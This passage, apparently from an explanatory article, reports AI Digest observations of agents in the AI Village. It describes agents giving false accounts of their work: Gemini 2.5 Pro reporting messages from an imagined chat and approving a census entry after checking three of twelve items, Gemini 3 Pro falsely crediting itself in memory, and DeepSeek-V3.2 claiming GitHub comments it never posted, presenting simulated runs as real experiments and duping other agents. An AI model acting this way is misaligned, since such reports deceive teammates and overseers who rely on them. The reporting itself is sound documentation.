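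Other agents used automation similarly. In June, according to AI Digest, Sonnet 4.5 counted 127,604 quiz completions before Binksmith made clear that repeating a small game was not impressive. GPT-5.2 solved 97,375 sudoku boards in a day. It labelled its wins at the text adventure *Zork* "automation-assisted replay", so readers could judge them for themselves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's award has not held up well. Kozobarich and Horwitz wrote that it "isn't known for hallucinations or false reporting", but they had begun to see some of both. The model imagined a chat icon on its toolbar, and clicking there opened a calculator. It then reported receiving messages through the imaginary chat, while using the real one to tell teammates that it could not reach them.

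According to AI Digest, other agents had repeatedly corrected Gemini for misattributed and invented quotations by November 2026. It also approved a teammate's contribution to the agent census after checking three of its twelve items. Later it announced "GO received" for a command that nobody had addressed to it. These errors concern what other agents had said and what Gemini had checked, so misunderstandings about buttons can't explain them.

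Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, once asked for a human volunteer to reproduce some supposed bugs that Binksmith had already blamed on the agents' own mistakes. The bugs could not be reproduced. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, without mentioning Binksmith. The model did not always remember its setbacks accurately, though Tekofsky was right that it kept working through them without the despair of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

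The newer GPT agents have made false bug reports too. AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* describes the agent reporting "dead buttons" in a game when its browser tab was just out of date. It withdrew each report once it refreshed the page. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same kind of mistake in 2025 and believed for weeks that the bugs were real.

In August 2026 the staff named DeepSeek-V3.2 the most misaligned model in the Village, with the highest rate of duping other agents they had detected so far. This is the closest the staff had come to ranking the models since Gemini's award. They did not publish the rate or say how they calculated it. DeepSeek sent 16.8 chat messages an hour in its room, nearly twice as many as any other agent there, so it had more chances both to mislead its teammates and to be caught.

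AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* gives several examples of false reports by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and it scored its own progress. During a campaign on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it reported posting seven technical comments and getting a reply from the person in charge of a project. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that DeepSeek had posted nothing. DeepSeek's score fell from 98 to about 30.

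It also reported running experiments for Kimi K2.6 on other models, then admitted that some of the runs were simulations because it had no access to those models. It once announced seven successes in a row based on the wrong script and a running time of 43 seconds, but the rerun took 563.9 seconds.

DeepSeek has since kept a public log of its corrections, so its errors are easier to find than those of an agent that doesn't disclose them. It also withdrew an outreach email that the staff had already approved, because it noticed that the email overstated a claim. Tekofsky doesn't mention the Claude agents withdrawing any of the dozens of such emails they sent in the autumn of 2025.
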